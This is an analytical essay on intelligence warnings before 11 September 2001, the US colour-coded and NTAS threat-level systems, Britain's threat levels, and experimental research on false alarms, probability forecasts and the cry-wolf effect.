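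The Commission checked these recent items and found them weak. The only report from that period that mentioned a hijacking came from a man investigators judged to be a fabricator. The FBI could not link the people who had photographed the New York buildings to terrorism. Neither the CIA nor the FBI could corroborate the anonymous telephone call.

Accounts conflict on how alarmed the White House was. According to a March 2004 press item on OODA Loop, CIA officials told the Commission that there seemed to be little alarm there even as the warnings multiplied. Tenet, who briefed Bush almost every day, told the Commission he felt that the President and other officials grasped the urgency.

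### Why fatigue explains little of the response

Clarke's group kept the alert up after 4 July, even though some of the most urgent warnings had already failed to come true. Officials with warning fatigue would be expected to lower it. On 5 July, Cheney telephoned the Saudi crown prince to ask for more help, the CIA briefed Ashcroft, and Clarke met officials from the domestic agencies. Later that month, because of the threats, Italy closed the airspace over Genoa and put anti-aircraft batteries at the city's airport for a summit that Bush attended. When Clarke reported that the spike in threat reporting was over, he argued for staying ready.

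The pattern of responses is also the opposite of what fatigue would produce. Embassies, military commands and the Counterterrorism Security Group heard the most warnings and did the most in response, while the FBI's field offices heard very few and did very little. The head of the Miami office learned how high the threat had been only after 11 September, and a supervisor on a terrorism squad in Washington did not know that it had risen. Repetition can hardly have fatigued agents who had not heard the warnings. The comparison between the groups is rough, however, because those who heard the most warnings were also those whose job was to respond.

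Officials had grounds for discounting the possibility of an attack at home, since most of the reporting pointed overseas. Watson told the congressional inquiry that he had been "98 percent" sure the attack would come abroad. The 9/11 Commission adds that nearly all the information about domestic threats came from human sources, while the information about overseas threats came mainly from intercepted communications, which officials considered more reliable. Discounting reports by type of source was rational, though it turned out badly, and it did not depend on how many warnings officials had heard.

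Leaders may also have learned too little from the millennium alert. Tenet testified that after Ressam's arrest there were no deaths, no hearings and no talk of failure, and that "we just assumed the system would keep working". He thought officials should have asked what the plot meant for security at home. On this account, the foiled attack made them overconfident in their defences, which is different from a cry-wolf effect, where they would have trusted the warnings too little.

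### Disbelief, belief without a plan, and warnings that did not arrive

The phrase "ignored warnings", often used about the period before 11 September, covers three different failures: a leader may not believe a warning, may believe it but have nothing specific to do about it, or the warning may never reach the people who could act on it. Only disbelief can be a cry-wolf effect, and it can also have other causes.

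Wolfowitz had doubts about the threat reporting, and Ashcroft may have lost patience with it. More widely, officials did not believe that an attack on the scale of 11 September would happen. In *Foresight—and Hindsight* (2004), the 9/11 Commission accepts that Presidents Clinton and Bush both understood that bin Laden was a danger, but doubts that either fully understood how many people al-Qaeda might kill, or how soon. It concludes that "the threat had not yet become compelling". The House and Senate Intelligence Committees' *Final Report* (2002) similarly describes a prevailing assumption that an attack of that magnitude could not happen in the United States.

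Clarke wrote to Rice on 4 September that one school of thought in the government saw al-Qaeda as a nuisance that killed about 20 Americans every 18 to 24 months. False alarms are an unlikely source of this belief, because the people who held it were extrapolating from real attacks. Al-Qaeda and its affiliates had killed fewer than 50 Americans before 11 September, including those who died in the 1998 bombings of two embassies in East Africa and on the USS Cole. In the same note, even Clarke asked Rice to imagine a day when hundreds of Americans had died, not thousands.

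More often, officials believed the warnings but had nothing specific to act on. Watson felt deeply that something was going to happen, but told the Commission that the information was "nebulous". Bush said that he asked what the government was doing about each threat Tenet brought him, and that there was no "actionable intelligence" for the United States. He was frustrated that a strategy to eliminate al-Qaeda was taking so long, but not with the response to particular threats. This account is favourable to him, but the Commission's own findings largely support it, since the threat reports of that summer gave few details of time, place, method or target.

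Under the cost-loss rule, an official who sincerely believed in the threat could still have reason to do little in the United States. If an attack somewhere was certain, Watson's figure implies a 2% chance of an attack in the United States, so a general precaution there was worthwhile if it cost less than a fiftieth of the loss it would prevent. Making sure that every field office knew about the threat would easily have met that condition. If one domestic attack in twenty would involve an airliner, the chance of such an attack was 0.1%, and a precaution on aircraft had to cost less than a thousandth of the loss. If officials expected hijackers to take hostages, as most of the reports about hijacking suggested, a stronger cockpit door on every airliner would not have looked worth the money.

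The failure to take simple general precautions is harder to excuse than the failure to foresee the method of attack. Agencies that worked overseas had experience of such threats and a "playbook" for them, as Clarke's deputy Roger Cressey told the Commission. The domestic agencies had no plan, and nobody told them to make one. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates airlines, mostly urged carriers to be alert. Between May and 11 September, it held 27 special security briefings for airlines. Two covered hijacking overseas, and none covered suicide hijacking. In June 2000, National Security Council staff had similarly told border and FBI officials that there was no information about attacks in the United States, but that their officers should remain vigilant.

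Many warnings also did not reach the field. On 5 July the CIA briefed officials from the FAA, the Coast Guard, the immigration service and other domestic agencies. The officials understood that they could tell their superiors but not send advisories to the field. The immigration service's representative asked for a summary she could share but never received one. Rice believed that the FBI had told its 56 field offices to increase surveillance of suspected terrorists. The FBI could find no such instruction, only a message of 13 April that asked for information about Sunni extremists and did not mention a domestic threat. In a conference call on 19 July, Pickard asked the heads of the field offices to have evidence teams ready, which would help only after an attack.

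Officials at each level assumed that others were dealing with the threat. Ashcroft assumed that the FBI was doing what it needed to do, which he later called a dangerous assumption. Bush found it "heartening" to read in the August article that the FBI was conducting about 70 full investigations related to bin Laden. The CIA had repeated the FBI's own figure, which counted each person in an investigation separately and included fund-raising inquiries, eight closed cases, four people in long-term custody and one who was dead. The FBI had overstated its response rather than the threat, and the President therefore had less reason to ask what else it should be doing.

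The failures differed from one audience to another:

| Audience | What reached them | What they did | Main failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forces and embassies abroad | Many warnings, often naming a region | Raised alerts, moved ships, closed the embassy in Yemen | None of the three |
| President and senior advisers | Many warnings, nearly all about targets abroad | Backed action abroad, held no meeting on the August article | Belief with nothing specific to do at home |
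| Aviation and border agencies | General briefings and calls for vigilance | Little | No plan, and limits on passing the warning on |
| FBI field offices outside New York | One message in April and passing mentions by telephone | Little | The warning did not arrive |

Judging by this record, the second and third failures caused most of the harm, and disbelief about the scale of the danger made both easier to tolerate. The only evidence that any senior official stopped paying attention to warnings because of earlier false alarms is the disputed remark by Ashcroft.

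### The leads that nobody joined up

While general warnings circulated among senior officials, more specific evidence remained at lower levels. On 10 July an FBI agent in Phoenix wrote to headquarters that bin Laden might be sending students to American flying schools. He recommended listing the schools and checking applicants' visas. The managers he addressed the memo to did not see it until after 11 September.

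In mid-August the FBI's Minneapolis office began to investigate Zacarias Moussaoui, who knew little about flying but wanted to learn to take off and land a Boeing 747. The immigration service arrested him for overstaying his visa. The local agents suspected he was planning a hijacking and wanted a warrant to search his computer. An agent at headquarters complained that they had worded their request to get people "spun up". The Minneapolis supervisor replied that this was exactly what he intended, because he was trying to stop someone from crashing a plane into the World Trade Center. The headquarters agent told him this would not happen.

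That exchange is the closest the record comes to an accusation of threat inflation, and the accusation had some basis. The supervisor was trying to alarm his readers, and his agents had no evidence linking Moussaoui to al-Qaeda. The British obtained such evidence two days after the attacks. Tenet heard about the case on 23 August in a briefing called "Islamic Extremist Learns to Fly", but he considered it an FBI matter and did not discuss it with the White House or the FBI. Pickard did not hear about it until 11 September.

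In 1999 the CIA first identified two of the future hijackers, Khalid al-Mihdhar and Nawaf al-Hazmi, as possible associates of bin Laden. In August 2001 an FBI analyst working with the CIA discovered that Mihdhar had re-entered the United States on 4 July, a day when many officials had expected an attack. On 28 August the FBI's New York office received a request to find him, labelled "Routine", which allowed 30 days for a response. The office gave the request to an agent who had never handled a counterterrorism lead.

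Nobody who worked on these cases connected them with the threat reports that were alarming senior officials. The Phoenix and Minneapolis agents needed colleagues who had heard the warnings and knew about both cases, rather than fewer warnings from Washington.

### Whether general warnings move anyone

Erik Dahl, a retired Navy intelligence officer, thinks that linking intelligence better would not have been enough. In *Preventing Terrorist Attacks* (Belfer Center, 2008), he challenges the view that attacks succeed because agencies lack imagination, strategic intelligence or the right organisation, arguing that it comes from studying intelligence failures. Investigators always find neglected warnings after a successful attack, but seldom check whether the warnings about failed plots were any better.

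Dahl therefore looked at plots that the authorities had foiled. In 1993 the FBI had an informant among men who planned to bomb the United Nations headquarters and other New York landmarks, and arrested them while they were mixing the explosives. In a later case, a shop assistant reported a video of men firing weapons and calling for jihad. The FBI watched the group for 15 months before arresting them in May 2007 over a plot to attack Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey. In such cases officials had precise, tactical intelligence about the plotters' activities and were willing to listen to it. In his 2013 book *Intelligence and Surprise Attack*, Dahl extends the comparison from Pearl Harbor to terrorism after 2001 and again finds that success depends on both conditions.

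The events of 2001 partly support him. The embassy in Yemen closed quickly after a threat against it, while warnings about unspecified "U.S. interests" led to calls for vigilance. The millennium alert supports him more strongly. Many of the same officials ran counterterrorism then, but they had in custody a man caught with explosives in his car, and the FBI mobilised nationwide. A different President and Attorney General were in office, though, so the arrest may not explain the whole difference.

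One weakness of Dahl's comparison is that the plots police foil are often the clumsy ones. He concedes that al-Qaeda's "first team" was behind none of those disrupted in recent years. Careful plotters may do nothing that a shop assistant would notice and report. His emphasis on tactical detail also does not explain why commanders moved a fleet out of port in June 2001 on loose warnings. Leaders can act on a vague warning if they have a suitable measure prepared.

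In 2001 the agencies had already collected a good deal of intelligence, whereas Dahl expects that the intelligence needed to stop the next attack has probably not yet been collected. Mihdhar and Hazmi were living in the United States under their own names. The 9/11 Commission compares the agencies to hospital specialists who each order tests and prescribe medicines without an attending physician to make them work as a team. It also found that the Counterterrorist Center had never worked out how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon, or drawn up indicators of such a plot. Suspicious people learning to fly large jets would have been an obvious indicator. The government had developed warning methods since Pearl Harbor, but in the commissioners' view nobody had really tried them on al-Qaeda, so the methods themselves did not fail.

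The Commission does not claim that connecting the leads would certainly have stopped the attacks. It thinks detaining Mihdhar and Hazmi could have derailed the plot, but that investigators who began looking for them in late August would have needed luck as well as skill. It does not believe that prompt action on the Phoenix memo would have uncovered the plot, though the memo might have led the FBI to take Moussaoui more seriously.

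The National Interest's *Signs and Portents* takes a view between these two positions. By the summer of 2001, it argues, the government had strategic warning of al-Qaeda's intentions and a good idea of its methods, and had to turn them into tactical warning. General warnings can help with that even if no leader acts on them, because they raise the probability that a weak lead points to a real plot. Suppose that evidence like Moussaoui's behaviour is 50 times as likely to turn up when a hijacking plot is under way as when there is none. If the chance of a plot is 1 in 10,000, the evidence raises it to only 0.5%, and a busy office may reasonably put the file aside. If the summer's warnings have already raised the chance to 1 in 200, the same evidence raises it to 20%.

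Dahl points out that the agencies that foiled the 1993 plot against New York's landmarks had failed to prevent the World Trade Center bombing a few months earlier. After the bombing, they looked harder for similar groups, and senior officials were more willing to listen. In August 2001, by contrast, the FBI officials who argued over searching Moussaoui's computer did not connect their lead with the warnings, so they judged it as they would have in a year with few of them.

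## Colour-coded and numbered threat levels

Most of the domestic officials who heard general warnings in the summer of 2001 had no prepared response to them. A coded threat level is tied to a response agreed in advance, so nobody has to devise one during a crisis. Officials who have seen the secret evidence reduce it to a colour, a number or a word, and everyone else can look up what to do at that level without seeing the evidence.

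The American armed forces use a threat-level system with five conditions, from Normal to Delta, each of which carries mandatory minimum measures for every base and unit. Troops who heard "Delta" in June 2001 therefore already had their instructions. After 11 September, the government tried to set up a similar system for the whole country, most of which it had no power to command.

### Five colours

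In the month after the attacks, the government issued a series of broad warnings about further attacks, and the public complained that they were too general. Tom Ridge, who ran the White House Office of Homeland Security, promised a standard system and announced the Homeland Security Advisory System on 12 March 2002. It had five levels of risk of terrorist attacks: green for low, blue for general, yellow for significant, orange for high and red for severe, according to GAO's *Homeland Security* (2004), an audit by the investigative office of Congress.

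The directive that created the system defined risk as the probability of an attack together with its gravity, so yellow could cover both a likely small attack and an unlikely catastrophe. Shapiro and Cohen (2007) report in *Color Bind*, their study of the system's failure, that the American Psychological Association suggested separating probability from gravity. The directive also set no standard of evidence for any colour, although a federal plan of January 2001 had described in detail what intelligence would trigger each of its alert levels.

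The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) took over the system in 2003. The changes that DHS lists in its chronology amount to eight alerts:

| Alert | Who was on alert | Length | Official reason for ending it |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2002 | Whole country | 14 days | Anniversary over, plots disrupted |
| February 2003 | Whole country | 20 days | Hajj period over, countermeasures taken |
| March 2003 | Whole country | 30 days | Review of intelligence |
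| May 2003 | Whole country | 10 days | Fewer indications, holiday over |
| December 2003 | Whole country | 19 days | Holidays over |
| August 2004 | Financial firms in three areas | 101 days | Permanent protection in place |
| July 2005 | Mass transit | 36 days | Long-term protection in place |
| August 2006 | Aviation | Over four years | Still in force in November 2010 |

Every alert above yellow was orange, except that flights from Britain were at red for three days in August 2006. The national level started at yellow and never went lower. Red was too disruptive to use nationally, since it meant closing public facilities and, as one official told reporters anonymously, "could create a real panic". In practice, the national scale had two levels, yellow and orange. DHS's *Homeland Security Advisory System* (2010), a web page from 2 November 2010, shows the nation still at yellow.

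Up to that date, the country had spent 93 days at orange, about 3% of the total. Suppose officials had been able to raise the level to orange before half of all attacks. An orange day would then have been about 17 times as dangerous as an average day (0.5 / 0.03), and a yellow day about half as dangerous as average (0.5 / 0.97). A citizen who saw yellow, which was labelled "elevated" risk, should therefore have felt safer than usual. If officials could not foresee attacks at all, the colours gave no information about the risk. The national level did not change after January 2004, so it could no longer distinguish dangerous days from safe ones.

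### What an orange alert cost

Only federal agencies were required to follow the system. GAO surveyed them, along with the states and territories, about the three national alerts between March 2003 and January 2004. Most agencies said they operated at high security whatever the colour, so orange usually meant little more than extra patrols. The additional costs ranged from about $190 to $3.7 million a day per agency. Over the first two alerts, these costs came to less than 1% of the agencies' homeland security funding for the year.

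The daily cost fell between the first and third alerts at 11 of the 15 agencies that supplied figures for both. Five of the 11 said they had been raising their normal security and so had less to add. A shrinking response to alerts can therefore come from better everyday security, without fatigue or loss of trust.

States and cities paid mostly for police overtime. For the first two alerts, which lasted 40 days in all, state agencies reported costs of between $7,900 and $8 million per state. The cities and counties within a state reported between $2,800 and $28 million. These figures are incomplete because states had up to two years to submit claims. One state also estimated its costs for a single alert at $3.7 million but could validate only $1.3 million.

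GAO found no reliable national total of the costs. The US Conference of Mayors put the cost to cities at $69.5 million a week in March 2003, but only 145 of its 1,185 members answered its survey, and it gave them no guidance on what to count. A think-tank director arrived at $1 billion a week by dividing a wartime appropriation by the number of weeks it covered.

Local officials received little guidance for this money. Many states first heard of a change in the threat level from the news. The advisory that accompanied the May 2003 alert listed nuclear plants, dams, petrol stations, trains, bridges, tunnels and banks as possible targets, and suggested that businesses consider installing caller ID. Some state and city plans were odd. Shapiro and Cohen report that, in national exercises, one state wanted to guard its bankruptcy courts against farmers angered by foreclosures that a red alert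 might cause. A major city planned to evacuate into a neighbouring state that planned to close the highways during a red alert.

Local officials soon did less in response to alerts. Phoenix put its police on twelve-hour shifts for the first orange alert but took no such steps for later ones. Utah raised its own level for the first alert but stayed at yellow for later ones because they contained too little specific information. Utah's officials therefore had a reason to discount the later alerts, and they had heard too few for fatigue to be a likely explanation. In March 2003, 73% of the public could name the current colour, but polls that year and in early 2004 found that only 57% thought the system useful and 9% had changed their routines.

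### How to persuade people who cannot be ordered

France's government can attach compulsory measures to each of its alert levels, such as replacing rubbish bins with plastic bags. Washington had no such power over states, cities and companies. Shapiro and Cohen argue that it therefore had to convince them that protection was worth the cost. For someone responsible for one of N possible targets, they write the chance that an attack will hit that target as

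P(hit | alert) = P(attack | alert) / N

Under the cost-loss rule, protecting a site is worthwhile if its chance of being attacked is greater than C / L, the cost of protection divided by the loss from an attack. Suppose everyone believes an alert means a 20% chance of an attack somewhere. If 1,000 sites are equally likely targets, each has a 0.02% chance of being hit, and protecting one makes sense only if the loss would be more than 5,000 times the cost. If the alert names five buildings, each has a 4% chance, and the loss need only be more than 25 times the cost.

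A government has two ways to convince people that an attack is likely. It can share its evidence, which narrows the list of targets, or it can build enough trust that people believe its warnings without evidence. Israel relies heavily on specific warnings and issued 578 in 2005. Shapiro and Cohen prefer building trust, because specific warnings can expose intelligence sources and because owners of sites that a warning leaves out will relax, even though terrorists can switch to those sites.

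The American system did neither. Its designers assumed that people would trust the national leadership, and included no way to regain that trust once lost. Every alert without an attack or an arrest then made the next one less believable. Shapiro and Cohen point out that none of the eight alerts ended because the authorities had broken up a terrorist cell. The official statement of September 2002 did give disrupted plots as one reason for returning to yellow, but the public could not judge how much those disruptions had mattered. As the system lost credibility, the press took it less seriously, which damaged its credibility further.

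Shapiro and Cohen's remedy draws on research into procedural fairness, which finds that people who cannot tell whether an authority is trustworthy are more willing to comply if they think it decides by a fair process. They propose that DHS negotiate with states and industry a list of protective measures and the kind of intelligence that would justify each one. The government could then order an orange alert with measures A, B and C for a particular region. A company asked to double its guards would know roughly how strong the evidence was without seeing it. The negotiations would also expose incompatible plans like those of the evacuating city and its neighbour.

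The original designers had wanted something similar and gave agencies and local officials a year to work out what they would do at each level, but those officials had more urgent work and never produced the plans. Shapiro and Cohen would start with the 46 most threatened urban areas and make federal grants conditional on participation. That might persuade officials to take part, but outsiders still could not check whether secret evidence met the agreed standard. In September 2003, DHS had decided to raise the level only on credible, detailed evidence of an imminent attack in the United States. In July 2005, after the London bombings, it raised the level for mass transit while announcing that it had no such evidence.

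### The suspicion of politics

In August 2004, 40% of Americans believed that politics explained at least some of the increases in the alert level. The clearest evidence that something other than the threat influenced the level comes from February 2003, when it returned to yellow. The official reasons were that the intelligence had changed and the Hajj was over, but officials told the press that the administration also wanted room to raise the level when the Iraq war began without going to red. The level went back to orange 18 days later. This was manipulation, but apparently meant to avoid a panic rather than to win votes.

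The sociologist Robb Willer found that George W. Bush's approval rose by about 2.75 points after major terrorism warnings, after allowing for the economy and other events that usually affect approval. This gives a political motive for issuing warnings, but does not show that anyone acted on it.

Ridge said in 2005 that some people had been "really aggressive about raising" the threat level, and that his department had sometimes replied, "For that?" Shapiro and Cohen take this as tacit confirmation of political pressure. But Ridge was also describing his department's resistance, and he did not say why these people wanted a higher level. Officials who feared blame for an attack would have pushed just as hard.

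The evidence from around the 2004 election is mixed and does not prove that officials raised the threat level to win votes. The national level did not rise in the ten months before the vote, which is hard to explain if the White House was using it to campaign. The only alert in that period covered financial firms and was based on unusually specific information. DHS ended it eight days after the election, which looks suspicious, though an election is also a plausible target for terrorists. Shapiro and Cohen's main argument doesn't depend on whether officials did this, because the suspicion alone was enough to make people stop listening.

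### Why a level stays up

In 2009 DHS asked a task force to review the system. According to FEDweek's *Federal Manager's Daily Report*, its leaders were Fran Townsend, who had advised President Bush on homeland security, and William Webster, a former head of both the FBI and the CIA. The task force's main findings, reproduced by Security Debrief, were that the system had worked reasonably well for institutions, which had used it to plan, but had met with public indifference at best and "a disturbing lack of public confidence" at worst. Half the members thought the colours clear and powerful enough to keep, and half thought they had lost too much credibility.

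All the members agreed that the level rose more easily than it fell. Fear of blame, which leads offices to pass on weak reports, also gives an official a reason to leave the level up. Another week at orange does the official very little harm, because cities pay for the overtime, while an attack just after a reduction would bring a great deal of blame. If the blame would be 1,000 times as bad for the official as another week at orange, the official is better off lowering the level only when the chance of an attack in the coming week is below 0.1%. In the earlier example, attacks occur in one week in 500, or 0.2% of weeks, so this official would keep the level up even in an average week.

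The chronology fits this account. Four of the five national alerts ended partly because an anniversary, a religious season or a holiday had passed, so officials could return to yellow without claiming that the terrorists had given up. Neither yellow nor the aviation alert was tied to a date, and officials never lowered the national level below yellow.

The task force wrote that "the escalators need to run both ways." It recommended three levels instead of five, with "guarded" as the normal one, and wanted any alert to end automatically after 15 days unless credible intelligence justified an extension. Six of the eight alerts had lasted longer than that. It also asked DHS to tell the public afterwards what had happened to each threat, which would at least give people a record to judge.

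### Alerts that expire

DHS announced a replacement, the National Terrorism Advisory System, in January 2011, with no colours and no permanent level. DHS's *Update to the National Terrorism Advisory System* describes two kinds of alert, "elevated", for a credible threat whose timing is only general, and "imminent". Wein (2016) explains in *Back to Threat-Level Orange* that every alert needed an expiry date, and that the Secretary of Homeland Security could extend it only after a further review. Because alerts lapsed automatically, nobody had to take the blame for lowering the level.

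The new threshold for alerts was high. DHS issued none after American forces killed Osama bin Laden in May 2011, despite widespread talk of revenge attacks and public demand for information. In December 2015, it added a third product, the bulletin, for general trends that did not amount to a specific threat. The first bulletin warned of people who radicalise themselves and was valid for six months. DHS renewed it in June 2016 and again in November.

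Wein, a former DHS policy adviser, thought this repeated the failure of the colours and that the public would eventually ignore "unending warnings which provide no tangible information". An expiry date does little good if bulletins are routinely renewed. Security Magazine's *DHS issues national terrorism alert due to recent acts of targeted violence* covers the seventh bulletin since January 2021, which again described a "heightened threat environment". By then the phrase had become a near-constant label, much as yellow had been. Government Technology's *DHS Issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* introduced a later one with "It's good for the next six months."

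DHS eventually let the bulletins lapse. One expired on 24 November 2023, and Chemical Facility Security News' *DHS Publishes Iran-related NTAS Bulletin* (2025) reports that no other followed until 22 June 2025, the day after the United States attacked Iran. The new bulletin, DHS's *National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin* (2025), ran for three months and again described a heightened threat environment. In the press release, reproduced in Iowa Homeland Security's *DHS issues National Terrorism Advisory System Bulletin amid Israel Iran conflict* (2025), DHS added that there were no specific credible threats against the country.

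A bulletin after a gap of 19 months is at least a change, but when a system rarely issues alerts, people can't tell what its silence means unless the system is reliable. When the United States and Israel began another operation against Iran on 28 February 2026, DHS issued neither an alert nor a bulletin in the first two days. HSToday's *Iran Strike Operation Epic Fury Underway* (2026), an opinion article, points out that, according to a notice on the system's website, DHS had not updated it since 17 February because of a lapse in federal funding. A reader could not know whether DHS saw no new danger or had stopped updating the page.

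In September 2026, before the 25th anniversary of the 2001 attacks, a DHS spokesperson spoke of "a heightened and increasingly complex terrorism threat environment". ABC News' *Federal bulletin issued ahead of 9/11 anniversary* (2026) also describes a federal bulletin that its reporters reviewed, but does not mention the National Terrorism Advisory System.

### The British levels

According to GAO, Britain in 2004 sent its threat levels to government, police and companies that ran critical infrastructure, but withheld them from the public. Officials wanted to protect their sources and avoid prompting terrorists to change their plans. They also saw little point in frightening people who could rarely do anything about the threat.

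Britain now publishes a national threat level. Black Country Radio's *How the UK's terror threat levels work* lists the five levels. An attack is highly unlikely at "low", possible but not likely at "moderate", likely at "substantial", highly likely at "severe", and highly likely in the near future at "critical". Unlike the American colours, these definitions describe only the probability of an attack, so readers do not confuse it with severity.

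The people who set the British level also have less to gain from it. The Joint Terrorism Analysis Centre, based at the headquarters of the domestic intelligence service MI5, sets the level independently of ministers, according to Shropshire Fire and Rescue Service's *UK Terrorism Threat Level Raised to SEVERE*. The Times of Israel's *UK increases terrorism threat level to severe*, which covers an increase after a shooting in Vienna, reports that the centre formally reviews the level every six months. Regular reviews give officials an occasion to lower the level without having to choose the moment. They have lowered it at least once, since it was "severe" after the Vienna attack and back at "substantial" by early 2026.

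On 30 April 2026, the centre raised the national threat level to "severe" again, a day after an attacker stabbed two Jewish men in Golders Green, north London. The government said in *UK National Threat Level raised to SEVERE* (2026) that the stabbing was not the only reason for the increase, because the threat from Islamist and extreme right-wing individuals and small groups had been rising for some time. There was no intelligence of an imminent attack. The level was still "severe" on 22 September, according to the banner on Counter Terrorism Policing's *Man jailed for sharing violent terrorist videos* (2026).

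The British system has some of the same weaknesses as the American one. CIR Magazine's *Terrorism threat level raised for first time in four years* reports that the April increase was the first change in more than four years. Throughout that time, the official position was that an attack was likely. The increases after Vienna and Golders Green also came when everyone had just heard about an attack, so the public learned less from them than it would have from an increase that didn't follow one.

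The British wording makes it possible to check the forecasts, unlike yellow's "significant risk". Police Professional's *Forces on alert as terror threat level raised* (2026) explains "severe" as meaning that an attack is highly likely in the next six months. If the level is right, most six-month periods that begin at "severe" should include an attack. The levels do not specify how large an attack must be, so a single stabbing might count.

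## Wording, explanation and track record: what keeps a warning credible

The British threat levels describe the chance of an attack in words and leave most people to work out for themselves what to do. A warning could instead give the chance as a number, recommend an action, or do both. The choice matters most after a false alarm. If no attack comes, a service that told its principal to mobilise looks wrong, but one that gave a 20% chance of attack has not been contradicted.

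### A probability, a recommendation or both

In *Cry Wolf or Equivocate?*, Bolton and Katok (2018) tested these formats on 240 students, who each played 100 rounds of a game built on the cost-loss rule. In every round, a player either paid for protection or risked losing 100 tokens. Protection cost 75 tokens for half the players and 25 for the rest. All players knew that the chance of a loss would average 50%, so without a forecast it was best to take the risk if protection cost 75 tokens and to pay if it cost 25.

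Some players had only this average to go on. The others saw a forecast before each round, which gave the exact probability of a loss, a recommendation, or both. The recommendations followed the cost-loss rule, so a player who understood the game could do equally well with any of the forecasts. The table shows how often players made the better choice:

| Forecast | Expensive protection: risk was better | Expensive protection: paying was better | Cheap protection: paying was better | Cheap protection: risk was better |
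|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77% | 22% | 70% | 28% |
| Probability | 81% | 88% | 78% | 94% |
| Recommendation | 86% | 62% | 87% | 68% |
| Both | 83% | 82% | 83% | 91% |

Recommendations worked best when players only had to stick with the choice they would have made anyway, but probabilities worked much better when players had to change it. When players with expensive protection needed to take precautions, 88% of their choices were right if they saw a probability, compared with 62% if they saw a recommendation alone. A government deciding whether to mobilise is in a similar position to these players. Giving players both a probability and a recommendation kept most of the two gains.

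Bolton and Katok attribute this difference mainly to a cry-wolf effect. A dislike of risk does not explain it, because recommendations were also weaker where protection was cheap and the unusual choice was to go without it. The researchers counted every wrong forecast, including those that favoured taking the risk and were followed by a loss. They estimate that each wrong forecast lowered the odds that a player would follow the next call to depart from the usual choice. The odds fell by about 5% if the player could see a probability and about 9% if the player saw only a recommendation.

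The recommendations were as good as anyone could have made them, so players who stopped following them were discounting them too much. Stating a probability reduces this error because people then know in advance that some forecasts will fail. Players showed no sign of fatigue: after accounting for the wrong forecasts, they followed the advice more closely as the rounds went by, although a session lasted only about 45 minutes.

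False alarms were also much rarer in the game than they are in intelligence work. If the probabilities were spread evenly, as a benchmark in the paper implies, advice to buy the expensive protection proved unnecessary about one time in eight. In the example of the service that warns before 90% of attacks, 28 warnings in 29 are false.

### How much a probability helps

LeClerc and Joslyn (2015), in *The Cry Wolf Effect and Weather‐Related Decision Making*, used a task with more false alarms. According to Insurance Journal's *How 'Crying Wolf' in Bad Weather Warnings Erodes Public Compliance* (2015), 354 psychology students played the manager of a company that salts roads. Salting cost $1,000 a night, and not salting on a freezing night carried a $5,000 penalty, so salting was worthwhile whenever the chance of freezing was above 20%.

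Most students received advice from a computer program. For one group, the program followed the 20% rule, and 29 of its 45 recommendations to salt (64%) were false alarms. For another, it recommended salting once the chance reached 10%, and 38 of its 56 recommendations (68%) were false alarms. Students with the more cautious program followed its advice less and trusted it less. Their decisions were also worse, by an average of about $37 a night. LeClerc and Joslyn call the effect moderate.

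Adding the probability of freezing to the advice reduced students' losses by about $50 a night on average, and they followed the advice more closely. Lowering the false alarm ratio slightly, from 64% to 60%, made no significant difference. Students who saw the probability still lost about $1,002 a night, roughly what they would have lost by salting every night without looking at a forecast. Following the 20% rule would have reduced the loss to $920.

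Neither experiment dealt with events as rare as attacks. If an analyst tells a principal that the chance of an attack this week is 3.5%, the warning may be urgent but sound reassuring. It would probably help to add that the usual weekly chance is 0.2%, and that a precaution costing 1% of the potential loss is worth taking whenever the chance of an attack is above 1%.

Numbers also make threat inflation easier to detect. *Severity influences categorical likelihood communications* reports that weather forecasters in Southeast Asia let the severity of an event affect how likely they rated it, seemingly without realizing it. An analyst choosing between "likely" and "highly likely" could do the same and inflate a threat without meaning to. Giving a number does not prevent this, but reviewers can compare the number with what happened.

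### Explaining a false alarm

A principal who knows why a warning failed can judge whether the next one is likely to fail for the same reason. *The role of trust in automation reliance* describes experiments in which students searched photographs of terrain for a camouflaged soldier with the help of an automated aid. They trusted the aid until they saw it make mistakes, and then distrusted even reliable aids. Students who had an explanation of why the aid might err trusted and relied on it more, even when it did not deserve their trust. A plausible but false explanation could therefore restore a service's credibility as much as a true one would.

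People can sometimes see the reason for an alarm themselves. Lees and Lee, in *The influence of distraction and driving context on driver response*, compared two kinds of collision warning in a driving simulator. Some sounded at random, and others responded to a situation that the system classed as hazardous but the driver did not. No collision followed either kind, so both were false alarms in the sense used here. The random warnings reduced trust and compliance, while those with a visible cause increased both.

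In a second study, with 118 students and expensive protection, Bolton and Katok explained to some players in advance how the recommendation followed from the cost, the loss and the probability. The explanation did not significantly improve their choices, but it reduced the cry-wolf effect of a plain recommendation by about 40%. Showing the probability reduced the effect by about 64%. Giving players both did no better than the explanation alone.

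Mackie's *False Alarms and Near Misses*, a briefing note for the UCL Warning Research Centre, concludes that people who understand why a false alarm happened will usually respond to the next warning as before, but that this does not hold for repeated false alarms. In South Carolina, people evacuated for Hurricane Fran despite the false alarm over Bertha, which fits this conclusion. But it is weak evidence that explanations work, because one false alarm should hardly change anyone's trust even without an explanation.

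Explaining repeated false alarms can raise or lower trust, depending on the explanation. The people of Carnation knew that their dam siren was faulty, which gave them more reason to distrust it. If the Dutch had learned in early 1940 that Hitler really had ordered an attack and then postponed it, they would have had reason to trust their informant more. A service that wants to be believed should therefore distinguish warnings that failed because the enemy changed his plans from those that failed because an informant lied. It also has to admit when an informant lied, or principals will have no reason to believe it when it says the enemy changed his plans.

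### Near misses

An explanation can also change how people see the danger. Robin Dillon, who studies risk at Georgetown University, defines a near miss as a real prospect of disaster that someone escaped by chance. In *How Near-Misses Influence Decision Making Under Risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) argue that organisations find it harder to learn from near misses than from obvious failures. Managers tend to count near misses as successes.

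In later experiments, reported in *How Near-Miss Events Amplify or Attenuate Risky Decision Making*, Tinsley, Dillon and Cronin (2012) found that the effect of a near miss depends on how people interpret it. People who saw it as a disaster that did not occur underestimated the next danger and took more risks, while those who saw it as a disaster that almost happened took more precautions. The pattern held for hurricane evacuation, Caribbean cruises and deep-water oil drilling, and among people with different levels of expertise.

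Dillon and Tinsley (2015), in *Near-miss events, risk messages, and decision making*, compared people who had read about an earlier near miss with people who had no such information. Reading about a harmless near miss made people more optimistic and therefore less likely to protect themselves against a hurricane, but did not change their general willingness to take risks. Dillon suggests in *Close encounters* that a near miss makes the hazard seem less dangerous but does not change how likely people think it is.

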